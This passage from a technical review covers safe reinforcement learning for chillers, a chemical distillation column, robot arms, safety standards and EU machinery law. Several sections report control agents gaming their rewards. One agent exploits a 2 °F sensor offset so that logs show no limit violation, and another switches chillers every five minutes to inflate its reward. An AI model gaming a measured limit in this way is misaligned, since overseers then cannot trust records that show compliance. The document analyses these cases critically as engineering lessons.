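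A counter like the one for the hot-water tank's valve would show whether the agent is allowed to switch a chiller, but not how much cooling the building will need later. Luo and colleagues therefore used handwritten rules, based on expert knowledge and past data, to set the number of chillers, and let the agent choose the remaining settings. They left out the order in which the chillers start because it can change only every few weeks.

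In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) tried to train agents to decide when to switch between two chillers in a simulator. The reward favoured low energy use, acceptable temperatures and equal use of both machines. One standard agent switched chillers every five minutes, since this evened out their use quickly. It earned a higher total reward than an agent that used each chiller for a few hours at a time. With rewards that penalised frequent switching, the agents had difficulty learning anything meaningful.

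The agent with the longer cycles has two levels. The upper level either changes which chillers are on or hands control to the lower level, which adjusts the temperatures, for between five minutes and four hours. This agent used 10% less energy than the one that switched constantly. However, the design allows the upper level to switch again after five minutes, so a plant with a two-hour rule would still have to mask the early switches.

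Wong and colleagues also tested a version whose upper level could act only once an hour. This prevented rapid switching, but the agent sometimes turned both chillers off to save energy. The building became too warm, and the hourly limit kept the chillers off for longer.

### A 47 °F setpoint under a 45 °F limit

One plant had a limit of 45 °F on supply water temperature, measured by a sensor in the shared pipe. Each chiller used its own sensor to reach its setpoint. In some cases the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the pipe sensor, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced a pipe reading of 43 °F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly 45 °F and saved energy.

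Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements the agent discovered. Whether it was safe depends on which sensor was wrong. If the chiller's sensor reads 2 °F too high, the water is at 45 °F, and the agent saved energy without harm. If the pipe sensor reads 2 °F too low, the water is at 47 °F, and the agent broke the intended limit although the records show no violation.

The agent's solution also works only while the sensor error persists. The team saw a large jump in the readings when technicians recalibrated the chillers' sensors. After such a correction, a setpoint of 47 °F would give a pipe reading of 47 °F, which is 2 °F over the limit. The networks retrain daily on all the data collected so far. One day adds only about 300 examples, compared with about 10,000 for a month, so the networks may take some time to unlearn the old offset.

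An action constraint that caps the chiller's setpoint at 45 °F would have kept the water at or below 45 °F in both cases, as long as one of the two sensors was correct. But it would have wasted energy whenever the chiller's sensor read too high. Engineers who write a limit on a measurement have to trust one sensor, and the agent will exploit any error in that sensor that lowers energy use.

While cleaning the data, the team found other faults, such as sensors stuck at one value and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. If an engineer writes an upper limit of 45 in Fahrenheit but the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 15 °C (59 °F) satisfies the constraint even though it is too warm. Checking the inequality alone would not reveal the mistake.

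### Later plants

Only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had put a controller in a real building, according to a count cited in the review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026). Most later projects also avoid exploring in the plant. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives the risk of overheating as a reason to train in a simulator. The resulting policy sets the airflow in one of Meta's data-centre regions, where it reduced fan energy by 20% on average.

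Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent purely on the logs of a commercial data centre in China. It controls the fans and water valves of the cooling units in two server rooms. The aisles that supply cold air to the servers have to stay at or below 25 °C, and the reward includes a penalty for each sensor in them:

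ln(1 + exp(T − 25))

where T is the reading in °C. The penalty is about 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 2.13 at 27 °C. Because it starts to rise below the limit, the agent can learn to stay away from 25 °C even if the logs contain no overheating. How close it goes still depends on the penalty's weight.

The data centre's operator also limited how many of a room's 11 cooling units the agent could control, starting with 4, then 6, and finally all of them. While most units stayed under their old controllers, those could probably make up for a mistake by the agent. Over more than 2,000 hours, Zhan and colleagues observed no violations, and the cooling energy per unit of server energy fell by 14 to 21%. In a two-week comparison, the old controllers also stayed below 25 °C. In a small test room with a stricter limit of 22 °C, two other learned controllers broke the limit, while the one by Zhan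 and colleagues kept it in all its six-hour runs.

Demand can make some limits hard to keep, such as the minimum share of its capacity at which a chiller should run. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, the agent ran chillers below this minimum more often than the rule-based controller did, for short periods when the campus needed less than 300 kW of cooling. If demand is below one chiller's minimum, running a chiller breaks this limit and running none may break another. The agent could probably still have avoided some violations, since the rule-based controller had fewer.

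A rule can change when engineers write it as a constraint. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls a factory heating network in Darmstadt, with a boiler, a heat store and two units that generate both heat and electricity. The manufacturer of these two units asks for an average runtime of at least three hours, but the agent's action mask requires every run to last at least three hours. This is stricter, since runs of one and five hours would also average three, but software can enforce it without keeping track of an average.

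A fallback also returns control to the old rule-based controller if the water temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves a fixed range (45 to 85 °C during production). The agent trained in a simulator, and the table compares it with the rule-based controller both there and in the real factory.

| | Old controller, simulated | Agent, simulated | Old controller, real | Agent, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
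| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Average runtime (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

The simulated test covered 90 days and the real one only three, so the real figures are less certain. They still show that the agent lost its cost advantage and supplied heat less reliably. The safety limits could not prevent the drop in reliability, because production needs water at 70 °C and the fallback's lower limit is 45 °C.

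The agent also switched the heat store frequently between charging and discharging. Lademann and colleagues think this helped keep the system stable, but it was very different from what the old controller did. The runtime rule covered only the two generating units, so the engineers would have to add another rule if frequent switching turned out to wear down the heat store's valves.

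## A butadiene column: operating limits, interlocks and what a clean record proves

The agent in Darmstadt did worse in the factory than in its simulator. Another simulator-trained agent has controlled part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022, and the companies behind it report that it has worked well throughout.

The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber. One of the plant's distillation columns separates butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible, and sudden cooling from rain or snow could make this harder. PID controllers had not managed this task. Neither had advanced process control, which predicts the plant's response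 with a mathematical model and adjusts the PID controllers' setpoints.

The agent sets the valve positions directly, whereas the chiller agents chose only setpoints and machine numbers.

### From the simulator to the valves

The project began in August 2020 as a joint test by Yokogawa, an automation company, and JSR, which owned the plant at the time. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a model of the column from the plant's design information, and the agent learned to control it by trial and error. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports about 30 learning trials. Because these trials ran on the model, any mistakes the agent made did not affect the real column.

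The engineers then fed the trained agent past operating data to see whether its output was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. This check can expose erratic suggestions, but it can't confirm that an unusual one is safe, because the log only records how the column responded to what the operators did. If they opened a valve to 40% and the agent would have chosen 55%, the engineers can't tell from the log whether 55% would have worked.

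The engineers also ran the agent on live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its suggestions. When its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the engineers trained it further. This account comes from Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored.

For the next six months, operators reviewed the agent's suggestions and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's main control system. The trial showed how the real column responded to those suggestions, but rejected ones never reached the column, so their effects weren't tested. The trial may also have missed some combined moves. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that a person can't operate both valves at the same time, while the agent can.

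In January 2022, the agent took direct control. Rule-based limits restricted its output, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Operators could switch the agent off at any time.

### The companies' results

The first run under direct control lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Nobody had to take over by hand, and all the product met its specifications. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and over the following year the agent kept control while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. It used 40% less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level (Yokogawa, 2023, footnote), so the plant's total steam use fell by less than 40%.

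Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said at a Yokogawa conference that by 2026 the agent had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

All these figures come from the two companies, which have an interest in a good result. They are still useful evidence, because the plant sells its product and its staff would soon notice if the column stopped working properly, and ENEOS Materials has kept the agent in service. But neither Control Global nor Yokogawa reports how often an interlock tripped or how often the rule-based limits changed the agent's output, which would show how close the agent came to unsafe operation.

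### Moves the operators had not thought of

During the 35-day run, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the agent. They were nervous because it used the valves in ways they had not thought of. The manager was not worried, since the plant had safety instrumentation and could return to normal operation. According to Yokogawa, the operators are now comfortable with the agent.

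Their unease resembles García and Fernández's rule that unfamiliar states are risky. An unfamiliar move deserves attention because nobody has seen its result, but it is unsafe only if it could take the column to a state from which nothing can keep it within its limits.

Suppose the level starts to rise during a rainstorm. An operator might adjust one valve, wait to see the effect and then adjust the other, whereas the agent adjusts both at once. The level stays closer to its target than it would under the operator if the simulator was right about how the two effects combine, but it may rise faster if the simulator was wrong. The move looks equally strange in both cases, so operators should judge it by what the level does next and how much time is left before it reaches a limit.

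A situation can also be new to the agent but familiar to the operators. The agent may have practised an odd valve movement many times in the simulator but never trained on a certain mixture of feedstock. In another project, ENEOS Corporation and the software company Preferred Networks use a learned controller that acts directly on a plant. They require it to indicate when the plant is outside the range of the controller's training, according to the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021). Operators can then be more cautious in those conditions.

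### Learning in a simulator as a safety choice

An agent trained in a simulator explores there instead of in the plant. Engineers then have to decide what range of actions the trained agent may use on real equipment. They can define this range much more coarsely than if an untrained agent were trying untested actions in the plant.

In an invented example, engineers let each valve move between 20% and 70%. Some combinations within this range would eventually flood the column. An agent that explored at random would sometimes choose them, so it would need a much narrower range or a check on every action. A trained agent should choose them rarely, if ever. If it does, the range mainly limits how fast the column floods.

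Engineers can therefore set the range according to how much time it leaves operators to respond. Suppose an alarm sounds at a level of 60%, an interlock acts at 80%, and the worst permitted combination of valve positions raises the level by 1 percentage point a minute. Operators then have 20 minutes to respond to the alarm before the interlock acts. If a wider range allowed the level to rise twice as fast, they would have 10 minutes. To calculate this, engineers need a rough idea of the flows but don't need to know the best policy.

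The companies have not published their limits. The Liaison Council's summary describes a Yokogawa and JSR distillation column, probably this one, at the stage when operators still made the decisions. The developers restricted the agent's output to the equipment's allowable safety specifications. They trained the agent on simulator data and tested it on a year of data from the real equipment.

This arrangement depends on the simulator. In the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, also from 2021, the Liaison Council explains that measurements from a real plant rarely cover conditions such as operation near the equipment's upper limits. A simulator can supply data for these conditions, but the Council asks developers to verify the simulator fully.

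That verification is hardest where there are no measurements to compare with. A simulator based on design equations still has some physical basis there. In a newer version of Yokogawa's service, software generates the simulator from two years of process history, according to PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025). Such a simulator could have the same weakness as the early chiller networks, which learned little about settings that the old controller rarely changed.

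### A separate safety function

An interlock that protects people is usually part of a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves. In the example above, the interlock would shut off the feed when the level reaches 80%.

Two international standards grade these safety functions by how rarely they fail. IEC 61508 covers safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers the process industries. The four grades are called safety integrity levels, or SILs:

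| Grade | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures, if in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours |

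The table's middle column is for functions that have to act no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shut-off. Its last column is for functions that act more often or all the time, and it would apply to the agent if the agent were the only thing preventing an accident in the butadiene column.

Suppose a company accepts one dangerous overflow in 10 million hours. Four years of operation is about 35,000 hours, ignoring shutdowns. If the agent caused no dangerous failure in that time, its failure rate is below roughly 1 in 12,000 hours, or one in 16 months, at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for clean batches in the bioreactor. The 35-day run alone shows only that the rate is below 1 in 280 hours, or one in 12 days. The agent would have to run for 30 million hours, or some 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure to show that it meets the company's limit.

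Many identical plants could collect the hours faster, but they would all have to run the same version of the agent under similar conditions. Strictly, the count of clean hours starts again with each new version, and the four years at Yokkaichi may not belong to a single one. Yokogawa reports that a more stable version took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, but it said in a 2023 press release that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different shutdowns.

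**Four clean years are far too few to prove the agent safe on its own, but they are enough with an independent SIL 3 interlock.** If the agent drives the column towards an overflow at most once in 12,000 hours, and the interlock fails on 1 in 1,000 of those occasions, the column overflows at most once in 12 million hours, which meets the limit.

Engineers can support the interlock's figure with evidence they could never collect for the agent. The interlock's parts are simple, many plants use the same models, and technicians can test them. Suppose an interlock fails unnoticed once in 5 million hours on average, and technicians test it every year. A fault then goes undetected for an average of about half a year, or 4,380 hours. The chance that the interlock won't work when it is needed is 4,380 divided by 5 million, or about 1 in 1,100.

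The agent can't be tested this way, because nobody can list all the situations in which it would choose badly. Software also fails the same way whenever the same situation occurs, rather than at random like a worn valve. For this reason, as the Liaison Council notes, the software part of IEC 61508 prescribes development techniques for each SIL instead of setting a failure probability.

Four clean years of manual or PID control would prove the same bound as the agent's record, at most one failure in 12,000 hours. Under IEC 61511, a company may not assume that an ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, however good its record. The standard requires separate protection because no single controller's record can be long enough to show that it is safe enough on its own.

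The multiplication is valid only if the interlock's failures are independent of the agent's. Suppose both use the same level sensor and it sticks at 50%. The agent keeps filling the column, and the interlock never acts because it receives the same reading. An interlock programmed into the main control system also shares hardware with ordinary control, and under IEC 61511 a company can count it as preventing at most nine in ten accidents. At Yokkaichi, the control system includes interlocks and works alongside separate emergency shut-off devices. Yokogawa does not give their SILs.

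### The Japanese guidelines

The Liaison Council, made up of three government bodies including the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, wrote non-binding guidelines for learned software in petroleum and chemical plants. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2021) sent them to regional fire authorities as advice. The guidelines do not allow a learned component to carry a safety function of SIL 2 or higher. The Council based this rule on international discussion as of March 2021 and said it would review the rule in later editions.

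For most learned components, companies can use a simple table to find how strictly they must control the risk of wrong outputs. The levels run from 0 to 0.2 and determine how thoroughly developers must check the data and the model. "Full" means the table is not enough and the company must carry out a full SIL assessment.

| Worst result of a wrong output | Output acts directly | A person confirms it | It only informs a person's decision |
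|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury or at least 100 million yen of direct damage | full | full | full |
| Lesser injury needing treatment, or at least 10 million yen | full | full | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or less than 10 million yen | full | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Scratches that people can easily avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and negligible damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the guidelines, software that suggests operating values belongs in the last column if operators weigh the suggestions against their own experience. The agent at Yokkaichi would have started there and moved to the first column when it took control of the valves. If a wrong output could injure someone badly enough to need treatment, the agent would be at level 0.2 before the move and need a full assessment after it, even though the agent had not changed.

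Under the guidelines, two kinds of protection around the agent can lower the required level again. An external safety mechanism monitors the agent's output and limits or overrides it, as the rule-based limits at Yokkaichi do. It lowers the level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, if it is always active and engineers designed it using a SIL assessment. An independent safety system, such as an interlock, protects the equipment whatever the agent outputs. If engineers can show that it is reliable, they may account for it when choosing the row. An interlock that rules out both injury and direct damage moves the agent to the bottom row, where the level is 0.

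This difference makes sense, because output limits are only action constraints, while an interlock responds to the state of the column.

The Liaison Council also requires developers to test a reinforcement learning agent before it starts work. It acknowledges that such agents may go into operation untested and improve as they run, but rules this out for plant safety. A tested agent may still learn in the plant. In its guidelines, the Council also tells companies to limit the agent's output range, because pushing towards the optimum can make a plant less stable, and to update the model when equipment or procedures change. The instruction to update the model is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model at Yokkaichi needed no update after changes to the plant. A company in that position should at least repeat the tests before it restarts the agent.

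Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the Yokkaichi project at Yokogawa, and Masataka Masutani, who headed production engineering at the plant's owner, had worked together on the committee that drafted the guidelines. The project follows the guidelines closely, as one would expect, so the match is weak evidence that other experts would approve of the design.

### Falling back to people

The guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC issued in December 2025 is also voluntary, and it covers infrastructure of all kinds. It recommends testing in the same order as at Yokkaichi, first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the plant. It also advises operators to set safe operating bounds that can reveal when a model has drifted, and to add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system to their existing safety procedures.

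The agencies are more cautious about letting AI control equipment directly, and they advise companies to limit this when no human is in the loop. At Yokkaichi, people monitor the agent and can stop it, but they don't approve each move. It is debatable whether this counts as having a human in the loop. The agencies accept safety thresholds and readings from other sensors as ways to bring a person in, so an alarm that prompts an operator to take over would probably qualify.

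The fallback itself may be the weaker point. The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to return to traditional automation or manual control, and they warn that operators who rely on AI can lose their manual skills. In the chiller plants, the fallback was an automatic controller, which needs no practice. At Yokkaichi, PID controllers and advanced process control had already failed at this task, so if the agent is switched off, people have to adjust the two valves again. Operators who did this every 15 minutes in 2021 may have had little practice since, and those hired later may never have done it. Operators could maintain the skill by running the column by hand for a few shifts a year, though this would use some extra steam.

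## Industrial robot arms: being able to stop in time, and what machinery law requires

In the butadiene example, operators had 20 minutes between the alarm and the interlock. A robot arm can hit a person next to it in less than half a second, so nobody has time to intervene. Before each movement, the controller has to check that the arm can still stop in time.

The arm's own joints also need protection. Manufacturers limit each joint's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Limiting jerk reduces vibration and wear. In a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, Kiemel (2024) builds these limits into the definition of an action.

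### Outputs that cannot break a joint limit

The agent's neural network outputs one number between −1 and 1 for each joint. Software then calculates the lowest and highest acceleration that the joint may have at the next step, and places the output between them:

next acceleration = lowest + (1 + output)/2 × (highest − lowest)

An output of −1 selects the lowest permitted acceleration, 1 the highest, and 0.5 a point three quarters of the way up. Every possible output stands for a permitted motion, so the agent can't make the unsafe proposals that masking, replacement and projection deal with.

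The highest permitted acceleration is the smallest of four values, one for each limit:

- For jerk, it is the current acceleration plus the most that the jerk limit lets it rise in one step.
- For acceleration, it is the limit itself.
- For velocity, it is the highest value from which the joint can bring its acceleration back to zero by the time it reaches top speed.
- For position, it is the highest value from which the joint can still come to rest at the end of its range.

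Suppose a joint is turning at 95°/s, with a speed limit of 100°/s, and is accelerating at 20°/s². Each time step lasts 0.1 seconds, the jerk limit is 400°/s³, and the joint is far from the end of its range. The jerk limit would allow the acceleration to rise to 60°/s² by the next step, when the joint would be turning at 99°/s. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow this. But bringing the acceleration back to zero would take at least another 0.15 seconds, by which time the joint would be turning at 103.5°/s. The highest acceleration at the next step that keeps the joint within its speed limit is 40°/s², which would lead to a peak speed of exactly 100°/s.

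The jerk limit sets the lowest permitted acceleration in this state at −20°/s². An output of 0.5 therefore means 25°/s². An output of 0 means 10°/s², so the joint keeps speeding up.

The lowest and highest values each correspond to a complete motion that brings the joint to a standstill without breaking a limit. Any output in between produces a weighted average of the two motions. Each limit is a range, so the average of two permitted values is also permitted. By the same reasoning, the joint will have a permitted motion at every later step. Sometimes the two motions are the same, so the output has no effect.

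Kiemel tested the mapping on a simulated KUKA iiwa, an industrial arm with seven joints. The agent had to maximise the average speed of all the joints, which means swinging them back and forth between the ends of their ranges. For comparison, Kiemel trained agents without the mapping and penalised them for breaking the position or velocity limits. A hard penalty set the reward to zero after a violation, and a soft one reduced it gradually once a position or velocity passed half its limit. The table shows results from 1,000 five-second runs for each method, with speed given as a fraction of the limit.

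| Method | Average speed, 240 decisions per second | Runs with a violation | Average speed, 20 decisions per second | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.92 | 0% | 0.92 | 0% |
| Mapping | 0.91 | 0% | 0.88 | 0% |
| Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% | 0.58 | 41.5% |

The soft penalty starts at half the limit, which probably explains much of the low speed of the agent trained with it. A narrower penalty zone might have worked better. Both kinds of penalised agent were slower than the agent with the mapping and still broke limits, in the worst case by turning a joint at 1.69 times its permitted speed.

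The mapping controls only the commands, so its guarantee holds only if the joint controllers follow those commands accurately. They no longer do so when the arm hits something or lifts more than its motors can handle.

### Checking that the arm can still brake

The average of two safe motions can still cause a collision. An arm may be able to pass a post on the left or on the right, but the average of those paths runs into the post. Kiemel therefore adds a second check, which simulates each proposed movement followed by braking all the joints to a standstill. If the simulation shows no collision and no excessive torque, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise it carries out the braking motion that passed the check one step earlier.

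This is the same recovery test as for the gas turbine, with braking as the backup policy. Braking is quick, so the simulation is short enough to run before every movement. If the robot's base is stable and nothing else in the area moves, the check guarantees that the robot won't hit itself or a fixed obstacle. It can also cover several arms if one controller runs them all. The guarantee depends on the simulator having the correct shapes and positions of objects, and Kiemel suggests a safety distance to allow for errors in the geometry.

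Kiemel trained agents in simulation with up to three industrial robots and with a humanoid, then transferred some agents to a real industrial arm. In one real test, the arm balanced a ball on a plate while following a path. The braking checks also ran on the real arm. These tests show that the calculations are fast enough and that a real arm can follow the resulting motions. They are weaker evidence about rare collisions, because those would take far more hours of operation to appear.

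### Obstacles that move

A moving obstacle can hit a stopped arm, so braking alone does not prevent every collision. Kiemel therefore trains a second agent solely to avoid collisions and uses it instead of braking as the backup. Simulating each action once would be slow, because evasive movements last longer than braking, and it would not be enough, because the obstacles may behave unpredictably.

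A neural network replaces the simulation. It learns from many simulated runs to estimate the risk that an action will lead to a collision even if the evasive agent takes over. If the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the evasive agent acts instead. This reduced collisions from the start of the main agent's training, and the method ran fast enough for a real robot. However, the estimates can be wrong, so Kiemel does not claim a guarantee.

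*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also changes what an action means, and takes people into account. A neural network estimates the distance from several points on the robot to the surface of a person's body. As one of these distances approaches the minimum allowed, the software narrows the agent's choice to movements that don't reduce it further, given the person's current velocity.

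They demonstrated this on a real robot that carried a cup of water past a person reaching for an orange. They describe the protection as local. It keeps the next small movement within the constraints but does not check whether the arm could stop if the person suddenly changed direction.

### Everywhere a person could be

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) does give a safety guarantee around moving people. Its method uses reachability analysis to calculate every place a person could occupy in the next moments, given a limit on how fast people move. It does the same for the arm, allowing for disturbances and measurement errors.

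Each of the agent's actions lasts several short time steps. At every step, a shield adds a stopping motion to the next step of the planned movement. It divides the time both would take into short intervals and checks whether the arm and the person could be in the same place during any of them. If they could, the arm doesn't take the step and instead carries out the last stopping motion that passed this check. An arm that starts at a standstill therefore always has a verified way to stop.

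If a person can move at 1.6 metres per second and the check covers half a second, the region where the person could be expands by 16 cm in all directions every tenth of a second, reaching 80 cm by the end of the check. Because the region covers all directions, the shield doesn't have to predict which way the person will go.

Whether a controller can guarantee safety depends on what counts as safe. Following the robot standard ISO 10218-1, Thumm and colleagues treat a fully stopped arm as safe, even if somebody then walks into it. Kiemel counts that contact as a collision, and no controller can rule out such collisions when people are free to move. The first definition makes a guarantee possible, and it is reasonable for a smooth arm holding nothing dangerous.

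This definition fails in one of the test environments of Thumm and colleagues. A simulated vehicle had to press certain buttons and avoid others, but a permitted button could become forbidden while the vehicle was touching it. Stopping there did not help, so they left the button rule out of the shield.

### Avoiding the need for an emergency stop

Frequent emergency stops waste time and strain the robot. Penalising the agent for each stop raises the earlier problem of how large to make the penalty. In one vehicle task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent avoided interventions above all else and performed much worse.

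Thumm and colleagues instead check the agent's whole action before it starts, including a stop at the end. If the action might trigger the shield, they change it in one of two ways:

- Replacement tries random actions and uses the first one that passes the check.
- Projection draws a straight line from the robot's current position to where the action would have taken it, and looks for the farthest point that the robot can reach along the line without a possible collision. If the movement to that point fails the full check, the software tries points closer to the start.

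If neither finds anything, the robot carries out a neutral action, such as no change in position. The shield stays active throughout, so a failed search leads to an emergency stop but doesn't endanger anyone. The projection looks for a nearby position, whereas the formula in the learned safety layer finds the smallest change to the command.

In the main test, a simulated arm with six joints had to reach a target near a person. The person followed recorded movements that began at random positions. Thumm and colleagues trained each kind of agent five times, for a million steps each time. With the shield alone, the arm made an emergency stop in 2.5% of steps, and in up to 7.5% at the beginning of training. Adding either replacement or projection reduced the rate to about 0.25%, which is one stop instead of ten in an episode of 400 steps. Replacement did not reduce the reward, and projection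 reduced it slightly.

In the vehicle tasks, each run ten times, projection was clearly better. It greatly reduced the number of interventions for a slight loss of reward, while replacement often found no action that passed. Random search may work better for the arm because the arm's actions are small displacements in any direction, including away from the person, whereas a vehicle that is already moving has fewer safe actions to choose from.

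Thumm and colleagues also tried constrained reinforcement learning, with an adjustable penalty for interventions, like λ in the first section. It did not produce a usable policy for the arm, even after extensive tuning. On a real arm, replacement and projection led to smoother movements and fewer stops, but they show this in a video and give no numbers.

### The protective separation distance

Robot standards reduce the same idea to a single number, the protective separation distance. This is the smallest gap between a person and a moving robot at which the robot can still stop before they meet. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share their space with people, calculates it as a sum:

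S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed towards the person, T_r the reaction time before braking begins, T_s the time needed to stop, and B the distance the robot travels while braking. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensors detect it, and Z for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot stops in 0.4 seconds. The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m in that time. If the robot is moving at 1 m/s and brakes evenly, it travels 0.1 m before braking and 0.2 m during it. These distances add up to 1.1 m. If C and Z add another 0.2 m, the system has to start reacting when the person is 1.3 m away.

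A slower robot can work closer to people. At 0.5 m/s with the same braking, it stops in 0.2 seconds, and the required separation distance, before adding C and Z, falls from 1.1 to 0.58 m. An agent rewarded for finishing quickly could therefore learn to slow down near people instead of stopping.

The calculated gap is sufficient only if people move no faster than the assumed walking speed. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m in half a second, so a gap of 1.1 m would be 0.7 m too short. The shield of Thumm and colleagues has the same weakness, because it needs an assumed maximum speed for people to calculate where a person could be.

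A reachability calculation can allow a smaller gap if it includes the arm's next movement. The full 1.1 m is needed when the arm is treated as heading straight for the person. When the calculation includes the fact that the arm is about to move away, 0.9 m is enough, because the person can cover only 0.8 m before the arm has stopped.

In February 2025, ISO published the third edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers the robots themselves (ISO, 2025), and a new edition of Part 2, which covers robot applications and cells. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, Part 2 now contains the material from ISO/TS 15066, including three ways for people and robots to work together. Speed and separation monitoring uses the distance described above. Hand guiding lets a person steer the robot directly. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can push or strike.

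The future of the older specification, ISO/TS 15066, is less clear. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, written from a robot maker's side, predicts that it will become a separate standard. The article also reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. According to IBF Solutions, the new edition divides robots into two classes, with lighter requirements for very weak robots. Most industrial arms fall into the stricter class.

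### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Unlike most standards, machinery law is mandatory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers, including companies that build machines for their own use.

Annex III of the Regulation lists the safety requirements. Three of them apply only to control systems that can work with different degrees of autonomy and whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving":

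- The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- If software performs a safety function, it must be possible to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it remains safe.

The first requirement is a hard limit, so a policy that leaves the space in 1% of runs would not comply. Any device that enforces the limit can fail, so engineers still need separate safety functions like those for the butadiene column.

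Another rule, which covers all control systems, requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. This explicitly includes changes made during the learning phase.

So a machine may keep learning, but only if the changes can't create a hazard. Kiemel's mapping fits this rule well for joint limits, because it enforces them for any network output, however the network changes. An agent that has only learned to avoid a limit is harder to justify, because more training can undo what it learned, as happened in Pong.

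The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that are foreseeable from the machine's intended evolution, including those from behaviour the agent hasn't learned yet. Nobody can list all of that behaviour, but with a shield or a mapping the manufacturer can assess the range of permitted motions instead.

Annex III also requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. Random exploration makes an arm's movements harder to predict, but software that has already calculated the next movement and the stop that follows it could display both.

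### What counts as self-evolving

The Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The term clearly covers an agent that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that learned in a simulator and no longer changes. If it doesn't, the three special requirements would not apply to many of the agents that companies are most likely to install. The general requirements would still apply, including the rule that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

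According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function, as well as machines with such systems built in. A robot arm would probably avoid this requirement if its learning agent only chose movements and a conventional system measured the separation distance and stopped the arm. It might not avoid it if it relied on a learned estimate of risk or distance, like those of Kiemel or Liu and colleagues, to protect people.

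Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function. That is sensible for now, since engineers can test a conventional stop far more thoroughly than a neural network. But it could also discourage manufacturers from using learned sensors that detect people better than older ones do.

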